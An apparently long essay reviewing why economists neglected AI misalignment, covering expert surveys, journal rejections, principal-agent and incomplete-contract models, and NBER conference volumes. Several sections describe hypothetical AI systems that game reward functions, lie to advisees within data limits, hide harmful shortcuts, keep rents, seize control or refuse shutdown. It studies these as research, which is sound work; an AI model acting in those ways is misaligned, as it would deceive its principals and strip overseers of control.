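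Karger and colleagues also measured why forecasters disagreed with each other, and they illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it does not, which averages to 4.4%. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%, which averages to about 2.8%. If B adopted A's 40% and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise to about 3.8%, so roughly two thirds of the gap between them comes from disagreement about the pace of AI. Karger and colleagues applied a more general version of this calculation, a variance decomposition, to the experts' answers. They found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI.

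This result makes disbelief in AI progress a weaker explanation, but it doesn't show that the category of capital is the explanation instead. Karger and colleagues had told respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay the use of AI. Economists who predicted modest growth mentioned these delays, along with an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. The result also calls for some caution because only 69 of the more than a thousand economists invited replied. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, but the economists who replied may still have thought more about AI than those who did not.

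In a reply to his readers, Byrnes said he was complaining about economists who had not considered AGI as a possibility at all. He had no complaint about those who accept that it would have drastic consequences but do not expect it soon, or ever. The economist Tom Cunningham described a similar omission of his own in April 2026, when he wrote that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything that people can. Others in the field may have had the same gap, though one man's recollection can't show how common it was, or whether his training caused it.

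The neglect extends beyond economics, which counts against the labels "capital" and "labour" as its main cause. Byrnes concedes that many computer scientists and neuroscientists are just as mistaken about AGI, and their work does not involve classifying inputs as capital or labour. A cause common to all these fields, such as the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, would explain the pattern more simply. However, Byrnes bases the comparison on his impressions and did not measure opinion in any of the fields.

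Forecasting records show that many groups did underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd does not list economists among the groups he scored, so his results cannot show that they did worse than other groups.

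The survey gives a hint that economists made a similar mistake. Their answers left a 39% chance for the slow scenario in 2030. On METR's figures, public models could already handle software tasks longer than that scenario's one-day freelance jobs by November 2026, with more than three years to go. But respondents also had to judge progress in other areas, including robotics, so they may still prove right about the scenario as a whole.

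Disbelief in very capable AI may explain why so few economists worked on AGI, but it cannot explain why those who did neglected misalignment. Trammell and Patel assume that machines can do everything, and Korinek writes down an equation for an economy with AGI, yet neither text gives the machines a goal. Possible explanations include a deliberate choice of subject and the habit of treating machines as property.

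### What the survey left out

The survey's questions are themselves evidence of what economists pay attention to. Karger and colleagues asked about growth, productivity, work and wealth, and none of these measures would show whether people can still correct or stop AI systems. They also asked about six policies:

- retraining for workers
- more modern unemployment insurance
- a universal basic income
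- a job guarantee
- a tax on computing power
- a "Manhattan Project" for AI

The last of the six policies would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI research and build infrastructure. None of the six was a safety rule or a programme of alignment research. Economists favoured retraining most, with 71.8% supporting it, compared with 37.4% for a basic income and 13.7% for a job guarantee.

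Some of the 69 economists raised existential risk without being asked about it. In written explanations of their growth forecasts, they listed it with war and social collapse as an extreme outcome that could make those forecasts wrong. So they were aware of the idea. It is unknown how many of the 69 took it seriously or how likely they thought it was, because nobody asked them.

The definition of the rapid scenario may also have steered respondents away from misalignment. Karger and colleagues counted an ability as achieved only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. An agent that often pursued the wrong goal would presumably fail this test, so respondents who pictured rapid progress had in mind AI that mostly does its job. However, a system that worked reliably until it had a chance to seize control would still pass.

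The same boundary appears in how Karger and colleagues chose whom to invite. To find economists who work on AI, they looked for publications in seven areas: labour markets, productivity and growth, firm behaviour, innovation, inequality, economic policy, and measurement. An economist who models catastrophe could qualify under growth or policy, but misalignment was not a separate area.

Karger and colleagues are unlikely to have omitted the topic out of ignorance, because Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported work on AI safety, funded their research. They set out to forecast the economy and may have left loss of control to other surveys, which is a reasonable division of labour as long as economists read those surveys too.

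### A shortage of formal models

Economists usually argue through models, but for years people worried about AI argued mostly in prose. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (Marginal Revolution, April 2023), a reply to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had argued that natural selection would probably favour AI systems over people, and he put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his paper so convincing. He wrote that economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models, and that with the future of the world at stake, someone should build one.

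Cowen wanted the model to include selection and contracts. People choose which AI systems to use and recommend, so for a while at least, systems will evolve to please them. People can also offer AI systems the kind of contract that economists study as a principal-agent problem, in which one party tries to get another, with different aims or knowledge, to act on its behalf. Cowen suggested that a contract might get the best possible result from an AI system that is indifferent to risk. A system that dislikes risk would do less than its owner wanted, but often still a fair amount. If it did no work at all, people might stop investing in it.

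Both additions assume that people can still choose between AI systems and withdraw their money. Cowen reasonably limits them to the early days of AI, but they no longer apply if people lose control. A model with only these two additions would show how people might keep AI systems useful while they remain in charge, but not how long they would remain in charge.

Some readers on LessWrong thought Cowen was wrong to ask for a mathematical model of AI risk. One imagined someone ten million years ago trying to model the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and no trend in the data pointed to the invention of weapons. Another reader thought at least one part of the problem could be modeled: how much a system gains from each further round of improving itself. In a video game about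 building factories, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, and their number grows explosively. A compiler, the program that turns code into software, can also produce a better version of itself, but the gains soon run out. That reader offered $300 for a model of which pattern AI would follow. A third reader built a simple simulation and sent it to Cowen, who by the builder's account liked it but did not count it as evidence.

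The shortage of models can explain why AI safety researchers' arguments had little effect on economists. It is a less convincing explanation of the neglect itself, because economists build their own models, as they did when they thought AI might change wages or growth. Cowen's two ingredients were, as he said, very basic, so an economist who took the danger seriously could have started with them in 2023 or earlier. Growiec and Prettner had a formal model by 2025, and the trouble they had publishing it suggests that a model alone was not enough.

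### Reluctant journals

Growiec says that he and Prettner presented their paper on that model at several conferences and seminars, where economists received it well and raised no serious objections. But journal editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. *Futures*, a journal for the interdisciplinary study of the future, told them the topic was outside its scope.

When a journal finally sent the paper out for review, the referees recommended against publishing it. Both complained that the probabilities of doom lacked factual support. One also found the definitions of alignment and of an AI's willingness to accept correction too abstract to put into practice. The referees also thought it too absolute to assume that an AI takeover could never be reversed. Growiec answered that nobody can measure the frequency of human extinction from past cases, and that the paper's main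 argument does not depend on any particular probability. He offered no practical method of alignment because nobody has solved alignment yet.

He gives two reasons for the journals' reluctance. They prefer studies based on data, but AI changes so fast that the data are out of date by the time a study appears. He also suspects that the subject of extinction frightens editors. He can point to exceptions, including an invited volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research and a warning about existential risk that the economist Chad Jones published in a leading journal. Another researcher replied that they had gotten about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, despite many rejections.

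Growiec's experience is useful evidence, but it comes from one disappointed author. Economics journals reject most of what they receive, and a paper can be rejected for reasons its authors do not accept. Showing that the topic of existential risk hurt his paper's chances would require comparing it with papers of similar quality on safer subjects.

Journal review also can't explain what economists leave out when no referee is involved. Trammell and Patel published their essay on Substack, where they could have written about misalignment at any length. Karger and colleagues released their survey as a working paper, and they chose the questions long before any journal reviewed it. Researchers who need publications for their careers may avoid the subject even in informal writing, but this is a less plausible explanation for Trammell and Patel's essay, which was already speculative enough to discuss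 who will own the galaxies.

The explanation that blames journals overlaps with the one that blames the old categories. In a comment under Kulveit's essay, Growiec wrote that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to the established literature are much easier to publish. In growth economics, that literature divides inputs into capital and labour. An economist might recognise that AI could have aims of its own and still write about it as capital, because that paper is more likely to be accepted. The categories would then have kept misalignment out of the journals without hiding it from the economist. The referees' objections, as Growiec reports them, only partly fit this account. The referees called the probabilities subjective and the definitions abstract, but did not object that a machine cannot have a goal.

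## The case that economics already had tools for agents with their own goals

Growth and labour economists left goals out of their models of AI, but economists who study delegation focus on them. They ask how shareholders can get a manager to act in their interest, or whether a patient should trust a doctor who earns more by treating than by waiting. These are principal-agent problems, in which the shareholders and the patient are principals and the manager and the doctor are their agents. On this third view, economics already had the tools to study misalignment, and the economists who modelled AI as an input hadn't used them.

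### What an agent can keep

Suppose a project is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent who works hard succeeds 80% of the time, and one who doesn't succeeds 30% of the time. The agent needs to be paid 10 to make up for the effort of working hard. If the principal could watch the agent, she would pay 10 for hard work and keep 70 on average.

The principal can see only whether the project succeeds, so she offers a bonus, b, for success. The agent works hard only if 0.8b − 10 is at least 0.3b, which requires a bonus of at least 20. At 20, the agent earns 16 on average for work that costs 10, and the principal keeps 64. The agent's extra 6 is an agency rent, the surplus an agent keeps because the principal cannot see or verify everything.

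Competition between agents does not remove the rent in the example. In a comment on Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), an essay that compares economists' models of delegation with scenarios of AI catastrophe, Wei Dai raised the possibility that it would, since rival agents could offer to work for less. But the principal should not believe a rival who offers to work hard for a bonus of 18, because that rival would earn 4.4 by working hard and 5.4 by not working hard. The rent survives because agents lose nothing of their own if they fail. If an agent could put down a deposit of 6 and forfeit it on failure, a bonus of 14 would be enough and the rent would disappear.

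An AI system could earn a rent without being paid a wage. Carlier and Davidson suggest that the rent might be extra computing power, which the system could use for its own purposes. The rent would then fall under the second entry point, what an AI owns or consumes.

### A reward function as an unfinished contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this theory to AI by comparing a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, to a contract. An ideal contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. People can't foresee everything, careful drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover the case where a hurricane destroys the crop.

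AI developers have the same trouble specifying everything they want. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of a perfect one.

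Economists have found that the best incomplete contract sometimes weakens the reward for measurable work. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. By the same reasoning, developers of a self-driving car might weaken its reward for speed, because they can't easily reward courtesy to other drivers.

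Another remedy is to sell the project to the agent. In the example, an agent who had 70 in cash and did not mind risk could buy the project, keep everything it earned, and work hard without supervision. The principal would get her full 70. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate this sale with giving an AI system the true human utility function, a complete account of what people value. The sale takes one simple contract with a wealthy human agent, but its equivalent for an AI system would require a solution to the alignment problem.

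They also explain that incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do because the law and shared norms fill the gaps. Suppose a robot earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it. She would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it, and a court would read a duty of care into her contract.

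An AI may lack people's background knowledge of what their community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will require systems that can predict this condemnation and count it against an action. They don't want developers to build in a fixed rule against breaking vases, since the right action depends on the case. If a robot is carrying boxes of urgent medical supplies, nobody may care if it breaks a vase.

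Their advice is less certain for systems that might rewrite their own reward functions or manipulate people. They suggest that willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of alignment, because a misaligned system has more to lose from correction than an aligned one. They also recognize that a system could exploit this by asking for input only where the answer would make little difference to it.

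Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote for AI researchers and did not ask economists to change their models of growth or wages. But they show that economists had thought carefully about agents who follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose.

### Hanson and Christiano on agency rents

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used the same theory to argue against worrying about AI. He was responding to a two-part scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the first part, people use AI to pursue things that are easy to measure, and the measures drift away from what people want. Police forces, for example, reduce the number of complaints while creating a false sense of security. In the second part, AI systems that seek influence spread through society until people lose control.

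Hanson read this as a claim that agency problems would grow until people were worse off than before they had AI. He knew of no support for it in the very large literature on agency problems. Economists had found that delegation becomes harder when agents hide more of their actions, results are noisier, or agents can coordinate more easily, but not when agents are smarter. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents those agents earn are modest. He expected rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. He also asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

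Christiano replied that those models assume the principal is as brilliant as the agent. He thought the child would be worse off if the king next door also got much smarter advisers. Competition between the kingdoms would become too complicated for the child to follow, and the child would have to give the advisers more and more influence.

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents, he said it did not. He expected ordinary rents to make AI systems collectively richer, and compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. In the numerical example, the principal gains 64 by hiring the agent, but the agent now holds 6 of the 70 they share, about 9%. Christiano's concern is what AI systems might later do with such holdings. A standard agency model ends before that point. In Carlier and Davidson's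 example, nobody would call it an agency rent if an agent spent her pay on a gun and later shot the principal.

They conclude that agency theory neither contradicts Christiano's scenario nor makes it more plausible. New models could still estimate how large AI's rents would be, which matters because Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems could become rich through rents. Without rents, the income AI systems generate would go to their owners.

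Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, in which a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people and pursues a badly chosen goal in ways nobody foresaw. Agency models usually assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent and can decline to hire. As a commenter under Hanson's post pointed out, a fully rational principal can therefore never expect to do worse by delegating than by keeping full control.

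The outcome is very different if the principal overlooks one of the agent's possible actions. Suppose the agent can take a shortcut that costs it 1, always produces the 100, and causes damage of 300 that appears only later. The agent prefers the shortcut because it earns 19 instead of 6. The principal loses 220 instead of earning the 64 she expected. She is 284 worse off while the agent gains only 13, so the size of the agent's rent is a poor guide to the harm.

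The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that economists may have neglected such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. He warned against treating this neglect as evidence that such outcomes cannot occur. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson also knew of only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

Hanson objected in the comments that every theory rests on assumptions that critics can call unrealistic. He pointed out that supply and demand is also a simple model with direct conclusions, and economists find it useful. Carlier and Davidson wrote that he had called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, but he had said only that people who think AI is radically different carry the burden of argument. He is right that a simple model can be useful, since the shortcut example shows exactly which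 assumption turns a modest rent into a disaster. But the example can't show how likely a principal is to overlook a shortcut, which is what people who fear this scenario and people who dismiss it disagree about.

Nearly all agency models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought people would soon notice if they could not enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using the systems. A commenter doubted this, since people might tolerate small losses from a system that was very useful overall, and a sudden takeover would leave no time to learn from mistakes. Another commenter thought "contract" was a metaphor for the AI's motivations, which the AI itself would want to preserve. Enforcement would then be easy, but the outcome would depend on whether the developer gave the AI the right motivations, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why that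 is difficult.

Hanson also argued that it was too early to work on AI agency problems, comparing it to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000, before anyone knew the details. That argument is weaker now that METR has catalogued dozens of real incidents.

### Agents that somebody owns

The fact that somebody owns an AI is not enough reason for economists to treat it differently from a manager or a doctor. Under slavery, the law treated people as property, much like livestock or machinery, yet economists have modelled enslaved people as having aims that conflicted with their owners'.

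Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, compared the costs and benefits of supervision and pain with those of ordinary rewards, in work that mainly requires effort and in work that mainly requires care. He used the comparison to explain how owners governed enslaved people in different industries, in antiquity and in the Americas, and when they freed them. An owner would not have to choose between pain and rewards for an input without aims, such as a plough.

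*Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe 1990) adds pain to a principal-agent model. It shows that threatening pain can be rational for the person making the threat, and that the threat falls on people with bad alternatives. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that an owner pays nothing for success but inflicts harm worth 20 after a failure. A worker who works hard then loses 10 in effort and an expected 4 in punishment. That total of 14 equals the expected punishment for not working hard, so the threat is just enough to induce effort. Leaving aside the cost of food and supervision, the owner keeps 80 instead of 64, while the worker ends up at −14 instead of 6. Because an enslaved worker cannot leave, as a free worker would, the owner does not have to pay a rent.

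In this model, ownership worsens the agent's terms but does not remove the conflict of aims. An economist could therefore have accepted that AI is legally capital and still modelled it as having an objective. The comparison is limited, since enslaved people were human and economists never had to guess whether they had aims. Developers can also try to change an AI system's goals, while a slave owner could only threaten or reward. Chwe used his model to discuss the dangers of rational-choice modelling.

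Carlier and Davidson note that people will own AI agents at first, and suggest studying enslaved people who managed to earn rents. This history could help show whether an agent can accumulate anything of its own while someone else legally owns it.

### Economists turn the tools on AI

By 2024 some economic theorists were applying these ideas directly to AI. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) observe that researchers had tended to model AI as a technology that lowers costs or improves information. They propose a model in which each person has an AI adviser with its own information and preferences. The older approach is the special case in which the adviser's preferences are trivial.

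In one model of advice, the adviser's payoff depends on the conversation and the facts, but not on what happens to the person afterwards. Developers who train a chatbot on users' ratings create a similar incentive, because users rate the advice before they experience its results. An adviser that maximises how helpful it seems may overstate a product's surprising features, even if it never says anything false. In one of the model's numerical examples, a rational user gains nothing from an adviser that provides only accurate information.

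Hadfield and Koh extend the question to markets and firms. In September 2025 they wrote that economists had largely treated AI as a tool, citing research on adoption, labour markets, harms from prediction and the wider economy. They dropped that sentence from their December revision but still describe their subject as a set of overlooked questions.

They warn economists against simply relabelling the human agents in a model as AI. Researchers do not yet know whether AI systems have stable preferences, and small differences from human behaviour can grow when many agents interact. The source of conflict may differ too. The agent in the numerical example earned a rent because it disliked effort. A developer can try to build an AI system that doesn't mind work, but nobody can be sure what the system is pursuing instead. Researchers who trained a language model to write insecure code found that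 it also suggested hiring an assassin to deal with marital problems.

Hadfield and Koh also trace how such errors could affect prices. If AI systems shop for people and sometimes misjudge what they want, each person ends up with a slightly worse basket of goods. In a large market, prices stay roughly right if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if millions of shoppers use copies of the same system, their mistakes may all be biased in the same direction, and prices will then stop reflecting what people want.

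One legal reform they discuss addresses the problem of an agent with nothing to lose. Governments could let AI agents hold assets in their own names, and courts could seize those assets to pay for damage. In the numerical example, a deposit of 6 was enough to remove the rent. But this reform would also give AI systems the independent holdings that Christiano worries about.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study an extreme form of misalignment. A designer must decide which patients to treat, with advice from an AI whose goal is either to help or to do as much harm as possible, and she can't tell which. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. She knows from past data that 40% of patients need treatment. The AI can lie, but she will catch it if its report contradicts her data.

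Suppose she reveals an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, the AI reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie fits her data. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −0.6.

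She can limit the damage by revealing less. If the attribute separates just under 20% of patients from the rest, the AI cannot trick her into treating the larger group, because it would have to report that at least half of that group, or more than 40% of all patients, needs treatment. So the AI can influence only whether she treats the smaller group.

| What the designer reveals | Best case | Worst case |
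|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that separates just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| An attribute that separates 40% from 60% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Given these payoffs, she should reveal nothing if she puts less than half of the weight on the best case, and the 40/60 attribute if she puts more than two thirds on it. Between those weights, she should reveal the attribute that separates the small group. Fudenberg and Liang find a similar pattern across many groups of patients. As the designer grows more worried, she withdraws information one group at a time, starting with the groups in which nearly everyone or nearly no one needs treatment.

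Their AI has a goal, so the model covers the first entry point, what an AI chooses. But the AI can only advise. The designer decides what it learns and makes every treatment decision herself, so she can never lose control. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) relaxes this restriction by letting the principal hand over decisions. Handing over every kind of decision is rational only with near-perfect alignment, but handing over particular kinds can be rational with moderate misalignment if the AI has enough knowledge or ability that the principal lacks.

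Fudenberg and Liang wrote in 2025 that economic theory had only recently begun to study misalignment. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) then applied mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules for self-interested agents, to the subject. These tools were already decades old, so economists had been slow to use them on AI, but neither the words "capital" and "labour" nor the mathematics had prevented them from doing so.

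### Why the tools rarely reached models of the whole economy

Almost all of this work concerns one principal and one agent, or a single market. Few economists have put agents with their own goals into a model of growth and total income. They could have done so, since an article on general equilibrium in slave economies, cited in Chwe's working paper *Violence in Incentives*, had appeared by 1971. Some work on AI is an exception, including *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*.

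Specialisation probably explains part of the gap. Hadfield and Koh leave growth and labour markets aside because other economists cover them well, and those economists mostly leave delegation to theorists. Each group can reasonably assume that the other is dealing with the rest of the problem. Korinek, who models growth, wrote a separate paper with Avital Balwit on whose goals an AI system should serve.

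Agency models also give a growth economist little basis for choosing a single figure for the rent across the whole economy. Carlier and Davidson call these models brittle because the size of the rent depends on the details of the task. In the numerical example, if an agent who didn't work hard succeeded 50% of the time instead of 30%, the necessary bonus would rise from 20 to 33 and the rent from 6 to about 17.

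Leaving agents' own goals out of the production function does little harm when the agents are human. If poor incentives waste a steady fraction of output, economists can include the loss in the technology term A, and any rents that managers earn are already part of some household's income. If rents grow in line with the value of the work, as Hanson expects, economists would be justified in treating AI the same way.

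That shortcut fails if AI systems keep their rents and invest them. An economist who classes AI as capital automatically assigns everything it earns to a person, so the old categories did make this possibility harder to see. Economists who study one principal and one agent would notice the rent, but they usually don't model what the agent does with it. Growth economists follow income for decades, but they don't account for income that an AI keeps.

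Combining the two kinds of model would cover the first two entry points but not the third. Agency theorists usually assume that courts enforce contracts, and growth economists assume that courts protect property. An economist who kept both assumptions could model AI systems growing rich at people's expense, but not taking what people own or refusing to be switched off.

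## Did economists turn attention towards distribution and concentration?

If AI has no aims of its own and courts protect property, an economist's main remaining worry is who gets the income. It could follow that economists wrote mostly about who gains from AI, and counting their publications would test this. It could also follow that their arrival drew researchers, funders or governments away from misalignment, but showing this requires evidence that some of them changed their priorities.

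### The subjects of two conference volumes

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in September 2017. The organisers invited about 30 leading economists to plan research for the next 20 years. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) published the results in the 24 chapters of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. An NBER conference on transformative AI at Stanford in September 2025 led to the 16 studies in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The organisers of that conference told participants to suspend disbelief and assume that AI could match the world's brightest people in almost every kind of thinking.

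The table places each chapter under one subject, based on the main question the editors describe in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Introduction* and in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. It leaves out the discussants' comments. The first row covers chapters mainly about what happens to people's work, income, or economic or political power, and the last row covers chapters mainly about AI that pursues unintended aims, escapes control or causes a catastrophe.

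| Main subject | 2017 conference | 2025 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Work, income and power | 9 (chapters 6–8, 10–15) | 6 (chapters 4, 8–10, 12, 15) |
| Growth, innovation and productivity | 4 (chapters 1, 4, 5, 9) | 3 (chapters 1–3) |
| Firms, markets and regulation | 6 (chapters 16–20, 23) | 3 (chapters 5–7) |
| Knowledge, decisions and research methods | 5 (chapters 2, 3, 21, 22, 24) | 3 (chapters 11, 13, 14) |
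| Misalignment, catastrophe or loss of control | 0 | 1 (chapter 16) |
| Total | 24 | 16 |

Work, income and power is the largest subject in both books, with 9 chapters in the first and 6 in the second, or 37.5% of each. A few chapters could be classified differently. Counting Hal Varian's chapter on industry structure and the chapter on international trade as work on concentration would raise the first count to 11. Moving Betsey Stevenson's chapter, which is about how people might find meaning without jobs, would lower the second to 5. Several of the nine earlier chapters are short, and the nine together fill only about 30% of the chapter pages in Agrawal and colleagues' book.

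So economists wrote about who gains no more than half the time, but far more often than they wrote about misalignment. The only chapter in the last row is Charles Jones's, on how much to spend on reducing existential risk. Hadfield and Koh's chapter on AI agents also discusses misalignment at length, so under a looser rule two of the 16 chapters would count. Both books come from conferences whose organisers chose the participants, so economists elsewhere may have divided their attention differently.

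Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged in the first book that no chapter focused on superintelligent machines, though several touched on them. The economist Patrick Francois came closest to discussing alignment, in a comment on Aghion and colleagues' chapter. He found it plausible that machines would one day do everything better than people, but people would still have to tell them what to optimise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the value-loading problem. Francois thought the problem was largely political, because people disagree about values and the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Even if people agreed on goals, developers would still have to get the machine to adopt them.

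Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, gave safety a place of its own. They named nine "grand challenges" for economists:

- economic growth
- innovation
- income distribution
- decision-making power
- geoeconomics, the use of economic strength for geopolitical ends
- information flows
- safety risks
- human well-being
- the transition to an economy with transformative AI

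The blog post *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画* (himaginary, 2025) reproduces the 21 questions listed under these headings. Five concern income distribution or concentrated power, and two concern safety. The safety questions are how to balance AI's economic benefits against its risks, including catastrophic and existential ones, and what economists can contribute to aligning AI with social preferences and welfare. Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the agenda lists more detailed questions, such as how the costs of safety compare with its benefits and how markets could encourage companies to build safe systems. An economist could answer most of these by studying the companies, without modelling what the AI itself pursues.

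Economists have kept a similar emphasis when they address the public. In 2026 Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and others organised a statement calling for urgent work on transformative AI. Large-scale job displacement is the only risk named in the three points that Forbes (2026) quotes. Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* describes policy essays in which economists discuss flexible safety nets and how governments could pay for them. The six policies in Karger and colleagues' survey likewise included no safety rule.

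### How AI becomes a question of compensation

Korinek and Stiglitz's (2017) *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* is one of the longest chapters in the first NBER book. They expect AI to replace workers more than it assists them, and they consider income distribution the main economic challenge it poses. In their view, economists who say that technology can make everyone better off should also explain how.

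Korinek and Stiglitz begin by imagining a market where people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. Workers would insure against falling wages, successful innovators would pay them, and everyone would gain from progress. No such market exists, partly because nobody can write a policy against an invention that nobody has thought of. Once people can describe the invention, the risk is already real and the premium is high. Taxes and transfers can replace the missing insurance, so Korinek and Stiglitz argue that compensating workers makes the economy more efficient.

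They then add machines that substitute perfectly for workers, as Korinek did in his later equation. The earlier illustration, with 100 units each of capital and human labour, shows the short-run effect. The first unit of machine labour earns its owner about 0.66. It also lowers wages slightly, so workers lose about 0.22 and the owners of other capital gain about the same amount. Each new machine adds to output and moves some existing income from workers to the owners of capital.

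In the long run, firms can build as much machine labour as they want, and growth depends on something they cannot build, such as land. The owners of that scarce input collect all the gains from further progress. A government can tax those owners without reducing output, because the tax does not reduce the amount of land.

Compensation can be cheap when the gains are large. In the illustration with 900 units of machine labour, workers earn 31 instead of 67, while owners receive 433 instead of 33. If a tax did not reduce the number of machines, taking about 8% of the owners' income would restore the workers' 67 and leave the owners with almost 400. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

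Fully compensating workers may be impossible if redistribution is expensive. Suppose an innovation gives its owners 10 and costs workers 8, but only 70% of any money the government takes from owners reaches workers. Even if the government took the whole gain, workers would receive only 7. They would have good reason to oppose the innovation, as the Luddites opposed textile machinery in England. When direct transfers are not available, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest combining changes to patent length with taxes on capital.

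In all these arguments, AI creates a conflict between people. The winners and losers are workers, innovators and owners, except in a speculative closing section on superhuman machines. Korinek and Stiglitz call distribution the primary *economic* challenge, which does not rule out challenges of other kinds.

### Whether attention moved away from misalignment

These books, agendas and policy texts contain no evidence that economists displaced work on misalignment. They show what economists chose to study, but displacement also requires someone else to have stopped such work. Good evidence would be a foundation that moved its grants from alignment to labour markets, or a government that dropped a safety rule after economists advised it to worry about jobs.

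A fall in the share of researchers working on misalignment would not show that attention had moved away from it. If 100 people study misalignment and 20 economists arrive to study wages, the share falls from 100% to 83%, although nobody has left. The economists might otherwise have studied trade or inflation. Their work could still have drawn attention away from misalignment, since ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money, but on this evidence that is conjecture.

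Some economists instead turned to other risks from AI, including catastrophe. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk with the same title as the NBER book, Growiec (2026) described his move from long-run growth to transformative AI and its risks. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, lists catastrophic risk first among its three topics. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, an online guide for economists, notes that much of the literature treats AI as a labour economics topic, and directs readers to a wider set of risks, including catastrophe from misaligned AI. It suggests that one reason for the neglect is that economists like to study trade-offs, so a paper about an all-or-nothing outcome such as extinction may be hard to publish.

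In *Economics and AI Risk*, Siegmann (2023) invited economists to work on alignment, two years before Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their nine challenges. Her agenda has two halves, governance and "controllability", which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. The governance half includes redistribution, for example through shared ownership of computing power or a promise by AI companies to donate exceptional profits. She also wanted economists to work out when society should ban certain kinds of AI development.

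In the second half, Siegmann explained misalignment to economists who knew little about it. For example, it might be easier for an advanced system trained to reduce reported crimes to threaten victims into silence than to prevent crime. She had doubts about using principal-agent theory here. She thought incomplete contracts illustrated why goals are hard to specify, but had not so far helped researchers solve the problem.

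She also proposed using other parts of economics. Game theorists, for instance, could study AI systems that can bind themselves to future actions. Such systems might cooperate where people would not trust each other. But two systems in a dispute might also rush to commit first and make incompatible threats that neither could withdraw.

Siegmann's agenda shows that an economist could include redistribution and misalignment in the same research programme without treating either as a distraction from the other. It does not show how many economists took up her suggestions.

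### Alignment with the operator and with society

Siegmann asked economists how AI systems could serve a whole society once developers could align them with individual users. Korinek and Balwit had already separated these two problems. In their terms, an AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes into account its effects on everyone else. For example, a shop's pricing system might learn to keep prices high by matching its rivals' prices. If the shop wants higher profits, the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned, because it harms customers.

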